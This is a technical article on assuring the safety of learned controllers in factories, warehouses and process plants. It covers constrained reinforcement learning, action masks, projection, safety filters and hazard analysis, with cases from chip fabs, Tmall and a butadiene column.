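# Safety assurance for learned controllers in factories, process plants and supply chains

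## What learned controllers decide and how their mistakes cause harm

A learned controller is software that chooses actions for a machine, plant or warehouse using a rule its developers fitted to data or simulated experience. Conventional control software either follows a rule an engineer wrote or computes each decision from scratch with an optimiser, a program that searches for the best plan under stated constraints. Firms now use learned controllers for dispatching (deciding which waiting job, batch or vehicle a machine or route takes next), replenishment (deciding when and how much stock to order for each product and location) and process control (such as setting valves in a chemical plant). Most of their possible mistakes cost money or delay a delivery, but a few could contribute to a fire or an explosion. How much evidence a firm needs before relying on a controller depends heavily on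 which of these outcomes is possible.

### Three decisions

A chip factory moves silicon wafers in lots through hundreds of steps. Some steps take place in diffusion furnaces, which introduce impurities into the silicon at high temperature and hold several lots at once. *Parallel Batch Scheduling With Incompatible Job Families Via Constraint Programming* (2024) lists the restrictions: only lots of the same family may share a run, nobody can add or remove a lot during the run, and no lot may stay in the furnace longer than its processing time, because the wafers could burn. Whenever a furnace becomes free, a person or a program has to pick the next batch.

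The warehouse decision comes from Tmall, Alibaba's online shopping platform. The decision is how many units of each product to order for each warehouse. It is typically made every four or seven days, and the goods take about a week to arrive. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 2025 a learned controller was making this decision for every product that Alibaba itself sells on Tmall, over a million pairs of product and warehouse.

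In process control, a learned controller from the control-system supplier Yokogawa now sets two valves on a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by boiling point. ENEOS Materials uses the column at Yokkaichi in Japan to purify butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa, reports that in 2022 operators were still adjusting the valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and capture as much waste heat as possible.

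### State, action, reward and policy

The state is the set of facts that determine what can happen next. At the warehouse it includes the stock on hand, the stock due on each coming day, and product features such as supplier, season and upcoming promotions. For the furnace it is mainly the queue. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispatcher, developed at the chipmaker Infineon and tested in simulation, that receives up to eleven attributes of each waiting lot. These include the time left to its due date, its wait so far and, for batch machines, what fraction of a full batch the available wafers would fill. A distillation column is harder to describe because it may have hundreds of state variables, as *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems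 Engineering* (2025) notes, and its instruments measure only some of them, a condition called partial observability.

The action is what the controller can change: the lots that go into the furnace, the order quantity, the two valve settings. The policy is the mapping from what the controller observes to the action it takes. In the Infineon dispatcher a small neural network gives each lot a score; the highest-scoring lot goes in, and the best-scoring lots that can share its batch fill the remaining places. At Tmall the network's output leads to a target for total stock, and a fixed formula turns the target into an order:

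order = max(target − stock on hand and in transit, 0)

With a target of 500 units, 180 on the shelf and 220 on the way, the order is 100.

The reward is the number that training tries to raise (or, written as a cost, to lower). For their industrial factory model, Stöckermann and colleagues calculate one cost for a whole simulated run of several weeks:

cost = (tardiness ÷ tardiness under the existing rules) × (throughput under the existing rules ÷ throughput)²

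Tardiness is the total delay of lots behind their due dates, and throughput is the number of finished wafers. Because the factory's formula squares throughput, a policy that loses 5% of throughput has to cut tardiness by nearly 10% to break even. Alibaba's reward weighs the share of days that end with a product out of stock against the average time a unit sits in the warehouse. In one set of tests, one percentage point of out-of-stock days counted as much as roughly two days in the warehouse. The column controller's designers had to balance a steady level, heat recovery and product quality. All these weightings are business judgements. Neither the factory's formula nor Alibaba's contains a term for physical harm, so training on them cannot teach a controller to avoid a hazard.

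Reinforcement learning is the usual way to find the policy. In the definition of Hoss, Schelling and Klarmann (2025), in *A Production Scheduling Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Real-World Constraints*, an agent learns by trial and error, interacting with an environment and receiving rewards. What it maximises is normally a discounted sum of rewards over time:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

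The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Later rewards matter because today's order affects next week's stock, and a production lot loaded into the furnace now affects queues at other machines for days.

The trial and error happens mostly in a simulator, where errors do little harm. Stöckermann and colleagues got their best results on large factories from an evolution strategy. It generates many slightly different versions of the network, runs each through the simulated weeks, and centres the next generation on the versions that scored best. Alibaba replays past demand through a simple model of its stock. ENEOS and Yokogawa built a simulator of the column from plant data.

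### Why firms turn to learning

The number of possible schedules grows very quickly with the number of jobs. Ten jobs on a single machine can run in 3,628,800 orders, and a chip factory has over a thousand machines. Solvers have handled schedules with up to a million operations, but in simplified settings. Stöckermann and colleagues argue that even if a solver could produce a realistic factory schedule within a few hours, the schedule would be out of date within minutes, because machines break down and processing times vary. A trained network needs little time for each decision because it does its heavy computation beforehand.

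Factories therefore often rely on hand-written rules such as "earliest due date first". These are fast but can be brittle. In the same study, giving priority to the lot with the least processing time remaining was the best of five rules on a model factory with five machines, but on a model with more than a thousand machines it produced over thirty times the tardiness of the best rule for that model. The case for learning is weaker where experts have already tuned the rules. The rules that Infineon's own experts had tuned for each group of machines were the hardest to beat.

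Alibaba's conventional method forecast demand and then computed an order from the forecast. For imported goods it searched thoroughly, which took a lot of computation. It used a cruder search for domestic products, which were far more numerous. Xie and colleagues report that Alibaba's earlier learned system needed a dedicated team of scientists, while engineers with one or two scientists could maintain the conventional one.

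At Yokkaichi, the alternative to the learned controller was manual control. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, standard feedback controllers and the more elaborate model-based layer above them had not managed the two valves well, partly because the weather kept disturbing the process. ENEOS therefore chose this column for the learned controller and left alone the control loops that already worked.

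### Where the decisions sit in an industrial site

Engineers divide a site into levels by distance from the physical equipment. The table adds the three decisions to the Purdue model as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies present it in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

| Level | What it contains | Place of the three decisions |
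|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | The column's valves |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers for one process or line | |
| 2: local supervision | Distributed control systems, operators' screens | Choosing the valve settings |
| 3: site-wide operations | Production management systems, data archives | Choosing the furnace batch |
| 4 and 5: business | Planning, purchasing, logistics | Ordering stock |

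The boundaries vary slightly between versions. ISA, the automation society behind the related ISA-95 standard, puts programmable controllers at Level 2. The versions agree on the upper levels. OPC Foundation's *ISA-95* places detailed scheduling and work dispatching at Level 3, and Control Global places inventory levels at Level 4. Level 3 covers time frames from seconds to shifts, and Level 4 covers shifts to months.

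A wrong valve setting affects the process immediately, and only alarms, automatic shutdowns and an attentive operator can then prevent harm. A wrong order first passes through a supplier, a carrier and a goods-in desk, and any of them may catch it. Decisions made further from the process therefore leave more time to catch mistakes, but they are also made with less information about the process. A purchasing system holds quantities and dates but usually not temperatures or pressures, so an order or batch plan that looks sensible at Level 4 can be dangerous in the reactor.

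### What a mistake can cost

The most common result of a bad decision is lost money or poor service, such as an empty shelf, a late lot, a warehouse full of unsold goods, or steam the plant didn't need to buy. Limits on these things are operational limits, and breaching them doesn't injure anyone.

Other mistakes spoil product or damage equipment. Production lots left too long in a furnace may have to be scrapped, and an unstable level in the column can push butadiene out of specification. These losses can be large, but insurance and spare capacity can usually cover them.

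The most serious consequences are injury, the release of hazardous material, and the loss of an essential supply such as fuel or water. Protection against physical harm is largely a matter of functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. CISA uses the word "safety" only in this sense and includes harm to property, so the term can also cover serious equipment damage.

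Two accidents show how a planning decision can end in injury. People made all the decisions in both, without a learned controller. *Runaway Chemical Reaction and Vapor Cloud Explosion* (2007), by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), describes the first, at Synthron, a small company in North Carolina that made paint additives in a 1,500-gallon reactor. In January 2006 Synthron had an order for 12% more of one additive than a standard batch would yield. To save the time and effort of running two half-size batches, the plant superintendent scaled up the recipe and made one large batch. The plant was short of one solvent, so the managers replaced part of it with another that boils at a higher temperature and used slightly less solvent overall. Nearly all the extra monomer, the reactive ingredient, went in at the start. The reaction gave off at least 2.3 times the usual maximum heat, more than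 the condenser could remove. Solvent vapour escaped through the reactor's access hatch and exploded, killing one worker and injuring 14.

The accident began with a batch-sizing decision and a stock shortage, and firms now give both batch sizing and stock control to learned controllers. A scheduler rewarded for finishing orders in fewer runs, and given no data on heat release, would rank one large batch above two small ones for the same reason the superintendent did. It could also repeat the choice for every similar order until somebody noticed. Better safeguards might still have prevented the explosion. The CSB lists several that the reactor lacked, including a high-pressure alarm and automatic emergency cooling.

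Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, had no suitable system for planning deliveries in advance from the two of its three pipelines that were under outside control. On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into a tank when its level gauge stuck. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge, enough to fill the same space in 37 minutes instead of an hour. A separate switch that should have stopped the filling was inoperable. More than 250,000 litres overflowed, and the vapour exploded. HSE's *Buncefield response*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, records over 40 injuries, no deaths and the destruction of most of the site, which had been the country's fifth-largest fuel distribution depot.

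The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account by the regulators of major industrial hazards, identifies the failed gauge and switch as the immediate cause and lists poor control of deliveries among the wider causes. Synthron's batch plan also seems to be a wider cause rather than the immediate one. A scheduling error can start a dangerous sequence or shorten the time for stopping it, but whether anyone is hurt then depends on protective equipment that should work independently of the schedule. A limit inside the scheduler, such as a maximum batch size, makes a bad plan less likely but does not replace that equipment.

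### How much the learned part decides

Learned software may only advise another program, or its output may be final. *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a critical review drawing on 148 works, distinguishes three arrangements according to which component can set part of the schedule so that nothing later can change it.

In a solver-led arrangement, a conventional optimiser makes the binding choices. A learned model might propose a starting schedule for the furnaces, but the optimiser is free to rewrite it. Authority is shared when both components make binding choices. For example, the model might permanently assign each lot to a furnace and leave the optimiser to choose the times. In a model-led arrangement, the learned model makes the binding choices, and the remaining software only translates, checks or blocks its output. The Infineon dispatcher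 is model-led by this test. Liu and colleagues wrote the test for scheduling, but it also applies to Tmall's orders and the column's valves, and both are model-led.

The distinction matters for any claim that rests on the presence of an optimiser. If the model has already sent a production lot to the wrong furnace, an optimiser can prove only that its timetable is the best one given that mistake. Liu and colleagues also distinguish technical authority from the organisation's right to release a decision. For six months the operators at Yokkaichi reviewed the controller's recommendations and entered by hand the ones they accepted (advisory mode). The controller then began to act without approval of each step (closed-loop operation). The valve settings came from the learned model in both periods, but the switch changed who could stop a bad one before it took effect. Liu and colleagues treat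 the three arrangements as alternative designs and reject the idea that a firm should progress from solver-led to model-led as it matures.

### Four questions for any piece of evidence

The same review gives four criteria for judging any kind of evidence, from a mathematical proof to a year of operation: feasibility, performance, applicability and recovery.

An action is feasible if it satisfies the stated limits. For the furnace, each batch must contain only one family, and no lot may stay in the heat too long. A feasibility check covers only the limits that someone has written down, so a check that omitted heat release would have passed Synthron's batch. Liu and colleagues found no direct evidence that an independent program checked the finished schedule in the representative systems they examined.

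Performance is how good the controller's action is. An order can stay within the storage cap and still be too small to keep the shelf stocked. Evidence of performance may be a mathematical bound, an average over simulated cases or a comparison in live use, and these support claims of different strength.

Applicability is whether the evidence covers today's conditions. Alibaba trains its policy on a model in which goods arrive after a fixed delay, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that such a policy may hold too little stock if the real delay is highly random. Liu and colleagues found less evidence on applicability than on feasibility or performance, particularly on how a firm detects that conditions have left the tested range and what it revalidates after a change.

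Recovery concerns what happens when a check fails or the decision comes too late. Staff at Yokkaichi can stop the learned controller and return to the conventional control system. A furnace could fall back on the old dispatching rules. A fallback helps only if it can produce an acceptable action before the deadline, and there is little published evidence on whether fallbacks can do this. One scheduling system in the review had a backup procedure that its tests never triggered. Another relied on planners to correct schedules, with no report of how often they did so or whether they finished in time. Buncefield shows why the fallback itself should be tested. The supervisors' screen there had a red emergency stop button for closing the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this.

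## How operating limits are written into a learned controller

A furnace dispatcher has to respect several kinds of limits. Some lots can run only on certain furnaces, cleaned wafers spoil if they wait too long, and the plant may have a monthly overtime budget. Engineers can write these limits into the reward, into the training procedure, or into software that sits between the policy and the machine. Their choice determines whether a limit holds at every step, most of the time, or only as an average over many days.

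### Four forms of limit

A hard limit, such as machine eligibility or a storage cap, must hold at every step. The maximum wait between two process steps in a chip factory is also a hard limit. Kalir and Mönch, of Intel and the University of Hagen, explain that process engineers impose these waits to stop oxidation and contamination of the wafer surface. A probabilistic limit may be broken occasionally. For example, stock may be required to cover demand in 98% of weeks. An average limit, such as an energy or overtime budget, applies only to the total over a period. A preference has no threshold. Planners want few changeovers between products, but they will accept another one for an urgent order.

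Writing a hard limit as an average hides individual failures. For example, wafers may be allowed to wait at most four hours. If one batch waits one hour and another waits six, the average of three and a half hours is within the limit, but the second batch may still be scrap.

A similar problem arises with service levels if the developer requires only that average stock cover average demand. Suppose weekly demand is roughly normal, with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20. Holding 100 units covers demand in about half of all weeks, while covering it in 98% of weeks takes about 141. Making the service level a hard constraint doesn't work either, because under this model no finite stock rules out an empty shelf. Even covering demand in 99.9% of weeks takes about 162 units.

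Unnecessarily strict limits waste capacity. If a plant with a daily energy budget of 2,400 kWh limits itself to 100 kWh in every hour, it can't run more furnaces when electricity is cheap. If a preference for few changeovers is written as a limit of four a day, no schedule is permitted on a day when one machine must make six products. Preferences are better written as adjustable weights in the reward. *Productization of Reinforcement Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Yedidsion, Norman and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial scheduling system from the equipment maker Applied Materials that uses such weights to set the trade-off between performance measures.

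### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model behind reinforcement learning. In it, the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. The constrained version adds a running cost for each limit. As *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines the problem, the policy must earn as much reward as possible while keeping every expected cost within its budget:

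maximise E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

subject to E[cᵢ₁ + γcᵢ₂ + γ²cᵢ₃ + …] ≤ dᵢ for every limit i

E is the average over chance events, cᵢ₁ is the cost for limit i at the first step, and dᵢ is the budget for that limit. The developer decides what counts as a cost. A late batch might have a cost of 1 however late it is, or a cost equal to the number of hours it is late. The average of a 0-or-1 cost is a breach rate, so it suits a 98% service level. Counting hours suits a limit where long delays do more damage than short ones.

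Under this formulation, a policy can fully satisfy its constraint and still cause several breaches a day. If every batch move has a 0.5% chance of a breach and γ is 0.99, the expected discounted cost is 0.005 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 0.5. A developer who sets the budget at 0.5 therefore accepts a 0.5% breach rate, which is an average of 10 breaches a day in a plant that makes 2,000 batch moves a day. The breaches may be uneven, since nine clean days followed by a day with 100 breaches give the same average. Discounting also gives later breaches less weight. A breach 500 moves after the start, about six hours in this plant, counts for less than 1% of an immediate one.

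*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* illustrates the method with a process that must stay below a maximum temperature, and warns that the resulting guarantee is only statistical. That is enough for an overtime budget, but a temperature limit that protects a vessel from damage clearly needs a stronger guarantee.

*Safe Score Matching* (2026) states the hard version of the problem, in which a function h(s) measures how far state s exceeds the limit and must be zero or negative at every step. According to the paper, most methods for learning safely through live interaction solve the average version instead. In principle, setting the budget d to zero would turn an average limit into a hard one, since costs that are never negative can average zero only if breaches essentially never happen. But no finite number of training runs can confirm that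 the breach rate is exactly zero.

### How training puts a price on breaches

The usual way to train under such a constraint is to charge the policy for its costs. The price is a Lagrange multiplier, λ, and the training target becomes:

reward − λ × (cost − d)

Training alternates between two steps, which *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. The algorithm first improves the policy at the current price. It then measures the cost of the new policy and adjusts the price:

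new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

η is a small step size. The table shows four rounds for an invented overtime budget of 40 hours a week, with η set to 0.05.

| Round | λ during the round | Overtime (hours) | Over or under budget | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | +20 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 50 | +10 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 35 | −5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 41 | +1 | 1.30 |

In the third round, the penalty λ subtracts 1.5 units of reward for each hour of overtime. The policy cuts overtime below the budget, and λ then drops. If the budget never restricts the policy, λ falls to zero and the limit does not affect training.

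In some stock problems the right price is easy to find. In the model in *A simulation-optimization approach for fractional, profitability-oriented inventory control* (2026), the service level moves in only one direction as the price rises, so a simple search that halves the remaining range at each step can find the right price.

The multiplier is harder to set when the controller is a neural network. It changes in response to breaches that have already occurred, and the policy then takes time to adjust to the new value. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this delay makes training swing between penalizing too little and too much, so the policy alternates between breaching the limit and being overcautious. The paper proposes adding a penalty that grows with the square of the violation and takes effect immediately. *Deep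 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another remedy, borrowed from industrial control, in which the multiplier also responds to the size of the current breach and how fast it is changing.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation* (Sengupta, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports such swings in a simulated warehouse task, combining partly filled storage containers, known as totes. Researchers at Amazon and the University of Pennsylvania developed the controller, which sent each tote to a human or a robot station. It was trained to empty as many totes per hour as possible under four limits: the number of large totes, the balance between totes being emptied and filled, and the queue at each kind of station. Two multipliers stayed at zero because their limits rarely mattered, while the other two oscillated throughout training.

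The theory behind this method guarantees only that the limits hold on average across the policies from all training rounds, so one policy may overload the human stations while another underuses them. A warehouse normally wants to run a single policy, so Sengupta and colleagues also looked for individual policies that met all four limits, and found them regularly across 20 repeated training runs. A representative policy emptied 20.5 totes an hour. A policy trained without limits emptied 61.8, but its queues at the human stations were so far over the limit that a real warehouse probably could not have sustained the rate.

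*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) works through a smaller production and inventory problem with a carbon budget. The unconstrained learner had an average return of 257.8 but exceeded the budget. The Lagrangian version stayed within it, but its average return was 178.4, about 31% lower. The exact solution chooses randomly between clean and dirty energy in one state, because mixing them uses exactly the average budget. Random choice is reasonable for a carbon budget that applies on average, but few plant managers would want it for a limit on how long a batch can wait.

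Researchers have also applied constrained learning to delivery planning, where the supplier decides which customers to restock and with which vehicles. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for the Dynamic Inventory Routing Problem*, Hasturk (2025) compared two learned methods with two conventional ones on 90 test problems with 9 to 15 customers. The learned methods balanced costs better overall. In problems with more customers, however, the conventional methods lost fewer sales, so a firm that cares most about service might still prefer them.

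The standard method uses the multiplier only during training. The finished policy does not keep a running count of overtime or breaches. If demand rises above the levels used in training, nothing in the policy brings the average back under the budget, so someone has to monitor the total separately.

### Penalties, masks, projection and decoders

The oldest approach is a reward penalty, in effect a fixed multiplier that the developer picks by hand. If a late batch loses 50 points and rushing a large order earns 60, a well-trained policy will let the batch go late. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Queue-Time Management in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Yedidsion, Dawadi and colleagues, 2022) shows that penalties can still work well. In the simulated plant, each lot spent 20 minutes in a cleaning station and then had 200 minutes to start in one of two furnaces, which took 600 and 700 minutes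 per lot. The learned controller decided when to release lots for cleaning.

Over 30 test runs, the controller caused no breaches beyond those already present in the starting conditions. It completed ten lots in an average of 32.1 time steps. Releasing a lot at every step was barely faster, at 31.3 steps, and caused about 30 breaches per run. A conventional rule that kept the furnace queue at a fixed length also avoided breaches but needed 55.4 steps. These are good results, but the simulator's processing times never varied. The reward only discouraged breaches, and no other component would have stopped the policy from releasing a lot too early.

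An action mask prevents a learned controller from choosing forbidden actions. The policy gives every possible action a score, and the mask replaces the scores of forbidden actions with a very large negative number, so that their probability becomes zero. Masks also tend to make training more effective. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the way a neural network shares its weights between states. Without a mask, when training lowers the probability of an action in states that forbid it, the probability also falls in states that allow it. An action that is rarely permitted, such as starting a special furnace recipe, may almost disappear from the policy before the controller first reaches a state that calls for it.

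A policy trained behind a mask never learns which actions are forbidden, and it fails if somebody removes the mask. Zabounidis and colleagues trained the network to predict the mask as well. In their tests on computer games, using the prediction in place of the real mask reduced performance by about 2%. For a hard limit in a factory, the coded rule is still the better safeguard, since a learned prediction will sometimes be wrong.

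Developers can also leave the mask off during training and switch it on at deployment. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) does this for a mobile phone network whose base stations have hard energy budgets. The policy learns from breaches in training to use energy carefully, and the mask then prevents any breach after deployment. Training breaches are harmless in a simulator, but a controller that continues to learn in the plant needs its limits enforced while it learns.

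Projection suits actions that are quantities. The policy proposes a setting, and an optimiser replaces it with the nearest permitted one, so a valve opening of 80% becomes 70% if 70% is the maximum. The nearest permitted action is not always sensible. Suppose a policy proposes ordering 200, 150 and 100 units of three products, but the warehouse has room for only 300 units. The nearest permitted order, by Euclidean distance, takes 50 units off each product. That halves the smallest order, which may be for the product closest to running out.

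*Logic-informed reinforcement learning for cross-domain optimization of large-scale cyber-physical systems* (Wan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extends projection to decisions that combine choices and quantities. In its simulated assembly plant, a matching algorithm assigns jobs to robots within the rules, and a second optimiser finds the nearest permitted motion settings. The paper compares projection with masking, using the same learning algorithm for both. With 10 jobs and three robots, the average scores were close, at −9.9 for projection and −10.5 for masking (higher is better). With 100 jobs and five robots, projection scored −31.9 and masking −67.2. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to projection's smoother learning signal.

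With a fixed decoder, the policy sets priorities and ordinary code builds the schedule. In list scheduling, the code repeatedly takes the highest-priority operation whose earlier steps are complete and gives it to a free machine that can run it. The schedule therefore respects the order of operations and the capacity of the machines whatever priorities the network produces. Infineon's dispatcher similarly fills a furnace with the best-scoring compatible lots, and Tmall's ordering formula is a very simple decoder that cannot produce a negative order. Liu and colleagues describe a variant in which the network predicts start times, the software keeps only the resulting job order on each machine, and an optimiser calculates exact times. This works only if the job orders on different machines are compatible.

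| Method | Does the limit hold during training? | Does it hold during use? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | No | No, though breaches become rarer |
| Lagrangian training | No | At best on average, in conditions like those in training |
| Action mask | Yes, if switched on | Yes, if switched on |
| Projection | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed decoder | Yes | Yes |

Masks, projection and decoders check one decision or one schedule at a time, only against the limits that somebody has encoded, and they assume that the data about the plant are correct. A safety filter goes further by blocking actions that would lead out of a set of states proved safe.

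### One furnace and three batches

A scheduler can satisfy many limits by starting a job later, for example when a machine is busy or an earlier step is unfinished. A maximum wait is harder to satisfy because delay causes the breach, and the decision that makes the breach unavoidable may come hours earlier.

Suppose a plant has one furnace with a three-hour cycle, and each batch must start in the furnace within four hours of cleaning. At hour 0 the furnace is empty and three batches are ready for cleaning. If the mask checks only whether the furnace could start each batch within four hours, ignoring the other batches, all three pass and are cleaned together. They start at hours 0, 3 and 6, so the third misses its limit by two hours. Once all three are clean, one will be late whatever the loading order.

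A better mask counts the furnace time already committed. The first batch has no furnace work ahead of it, the second has three hours and the third has six. Six hours exceeds the four-hour limit, so the mask blocks the third batch from cleaning. It can release that batch at hour 2, when the furnace's next free slot is four hours away.

The better mask still relies on a forecast. The second batch has one hour to spare, so if the furnace breaks down for two hours during the first run, that batch will be late even though the mask approved it. Cleaning the second batch at hour 2 would have left three hours to spare without losing any furnace time. The mask permits both choices, so either the policy has to pick the more robust one or an engineer has to add a safety margin to the rule. After a breakdown, the mask may permit no action. The feasibility proof for Wan and colleagues' projection assumes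 this never happens. A plant therefore needs a rule for this case, such as sending the late batch back for cleaning.

Real factories have many furnaces, product families and overlapping time limits. Yedidsion and colleagues, in the 2022 study, note that checking exactly whether capacity will be available becomes intractable in large cases, and their controller uses an estimate of the time needed to clear the work in progress. Zarifoglu and others at Applied Materials, who trained on real factory data, later ran into the same difficulty. A mask based on an approximate calculation must either be cautious, which wastes some capacity, or occasionally allow a breach.

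### A test of masking with breakdowns and random arrivals

*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (Lassoued, Lier and Schwung, 2026) tests a masked controller in a simulated workshop where machines fail and jobs arrive at random. The simulator is a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens representing operations move between places representing queues and machines. Each move has a condition, and the simulator turns these conditions into a mask at every decision. The mask keeps each job's operations in order and prevents any from starting on a broken machine. Work interrupted by a breakdown resumes after the repair. The only reward comes at the end of a run and equals minus the makespan, the time needed to finish all jobs.

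The study compared the learned controller with 12 dispatching rules, such as "first in, first out" and "shortest next operation first". For each problem, every method was tested on the same 100 random scenarios. All the methods chose from the same masked list of actions, so none could break an encoded limit. The results therefore measure how well the controller schedules within the limits, but provide little evidence about whether masking makes a workshop safer.

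On 20 small problems with breakdowns, the learned controller's average makespan was 84.8 time steps, against 87.5 for the average rule. Choosing the best rule for each problem in hindsight would have given 85.5. The controller matched or beat that best rule on 19 of the 20 problems.

The advantage shrank on larger problems, which ranged from 15 jobs on 15 machines to 100 jobs on 20. The controller averaged 3,002 steps and the rules 3,031, a gain of about 1%. At two of the eight sizes, the simple rule "shortest next operation first" took fewer steps than the controller: 3,575 against 3,627 with 50 jobs and 15 machines, and 6,268 against 6,297 with 100 jobs and 20 machines. When jobs also arrived at random, the controller's average gain was about 2%, but Lassoued and colleagues tested that combination only on workshops with four machines and up to nine jobs.

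They also trained a controller without the mask on a problem with 15 jobs and 15 machines. Whenever it chose a forbidden action, the simulator substituted a random permitted one. Learning was less stable than with the mask, and the final reward was lower. This supports masking over random correction, but they didn't compare masking with a well-tuned penalty. They propose training the network to avoid forbidden actions by itself, but don't report how often such a network would still choose one, which would matter to any plant considering running the controller without its mask.

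### Limits that nobody wrote down

Lassoued and colleagues' simulator contains no maximum wait, so its mask would allow all three batches in the furnace example. Gaps like this are common because researchers often start from a textbook model of a workshop. Hoss and colleagues note that this model leaves out transport between machines, limited storage space, set-up times and breakdowns. *SLAB* (2026) describes another gap, in factories that make building modules, where a module has to wait after some operations even though the machine for its next step is free. Earlier learned schedulers were built on the assumption that a job is ready as soon as the previous operation ends, so a mask based on that assumption would allow modules to move on too early and record no breach.

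A perfect score on encoded limits can therefore encourage too much confidence. A safety cage protects a person when the software, a sensor or the model of the plant is wrong. Wan and colleagues argue that guaranteed feasibility removes the need for safety cages and hardware interlocks while a robot's policy is being refined, but that doesn't follow from their proof, which covers the rules in the software and assumes that the model is right. They also report that the method handles only simple linear physical limits so far, and that more complex ones, such as avoiding collisions between several robots, could take substantial computation.

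One systematic way to look for missing limits is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), long established in the chemical industry. A team goes through a process one part at a time and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to quantities like flow and temperature. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what protection exists. At Synthron, a team applying "more" to the amount of monomer in a batch would have asked whether the condenser could remove the extra heat. The team could have used the answer to set a maximum charge for each recipe, which a scheduler could then follow. It could also have discovered that the alarm and emergency cooling were missing.

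Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) begins with the controller's actions, so it suits learned controllers, whose developers have already listed the possible actions. The analysts ask how each action could cause harm if the controller fails to take it, takes it in the wrong situation, takes it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For "send a batch to cleaning", asking about timing leads the analysts to examine the furnace queue. The same questions work for losses of money or service, as long as the team records which limits protect people and protects those limits by means outside the learned controller.

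Operators know limits that aren't documented, for instance that one furnace runs unevenly after a long stop. Advisory mode is a good time to collect this knowledge. When an operator rejects a recommendation, the reason may be a missing limit, so it is worth logging rejections with their reasons. Some rejections will only reflect habit, so an engineer has to judge which ones should become limits. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) presents an automated method that infers an unknown cost function from people's preferences. The inferred function is an estimate, so it may help to find candidate limits but is a weak basis for a hard limit.

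Limits also go out of date. Wan and colleagues assume that the rules stay fixed, and say their method does not yet handle changing regulations or hardware updates. In the furnace example, a new recipe might lengthen the cycle from three hours to four and a half. If the mask were still set to three hours, the second batch would be calculated to start an hour before its limit. The controller would therefore clean two batches together, and the second would start half an hour late.

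## What mathematical proofs guarantee

Test runs cannot cover every situation that a controller will meet. A proof can show that a limit holds at every future step, whatever the learned controller proposes, usually without analysing the neural network. Engineers place a small piece of ordinary software between the controller and the plant, model the plant, and prove that in this model the software never allows the limit to be breached.

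### Safe sets

A plant can be within all its limits now but have no way to stay within them. In the furnace example, three clean batches beside an empty furnace breach no limit, but one of them is bound to miss its four-hour limit. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess et al., 2026), a survey from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, therefore divides the states that satisfy the limits into two groups. A state is safe if some way of acting from it always avoids harm. From the remaining states, an unlucky disturbance can make harm unavoidable.

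An invariant safe set is a set of states that all satisfy the limits, and from which every permitted action leads to a state in the same set. A plant that starts inside the set is still inside after each step, so it never leaves. The set is robust if this holds for every disturbance within stated bounds, such as any daily demand of zero or more.

An engineer can prove safety using an invariant set that contains only some of the safe states. A smaller set may be much easier to calculate, but the software will then block some harmless actions.

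### A storage limit proved by hand

A site may hold at most 100 tonnes of a hazardous material. It has 60 tonnes on hand and 30 in transit, and a learned controller decides how much to order each day. A filter that looked only at the stock on hand would allow another 40 tonnes, and the site could end up with 130. The filter has to count the material in transit as well:

order ≤ 100 − on hand − in transit = 100 − 60 − 30 = 10

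The proof is by induction on the total of stock on hand and in transit. At the start the total is 90, which is within the limit. Now suppose that on some day it is at most 100. The day's order can raise it to 100 but no further. A delivery moves material from "in transit" to "on hand" and leaves the total unchanged, and use can only lower it:

new total = old total + order − use ≤ 100 − use ≤ 100

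The total therefore stays at or below 100 tonnes on the next day and every day after that, even in the worst case, when no material is used. Since the amount in transit can't be negative, the stock on hand never exceeds 100 tonnes either. Late deliveries don't affect this limit, because the filter counts material from the moment it is ordered.

If the controller proposes 25 tonnes, the filter orders 10. The proof does not depend on how the controller arrived at 25, so it still holds after the firm retrains or replaces the network. Tmall's ordering formula has the same property. If the stock target is capped at 100, the formula never orders more than that cap allows.

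The proof does depend on several facts about the site:

- The records of stock and of material in transit are correct.
- Nobody returns material to the site.
- No material arrives by another route, such as a transfer from a sister plant or an emergency order by telephone.
- The supplier never delivers more than the site ordered.

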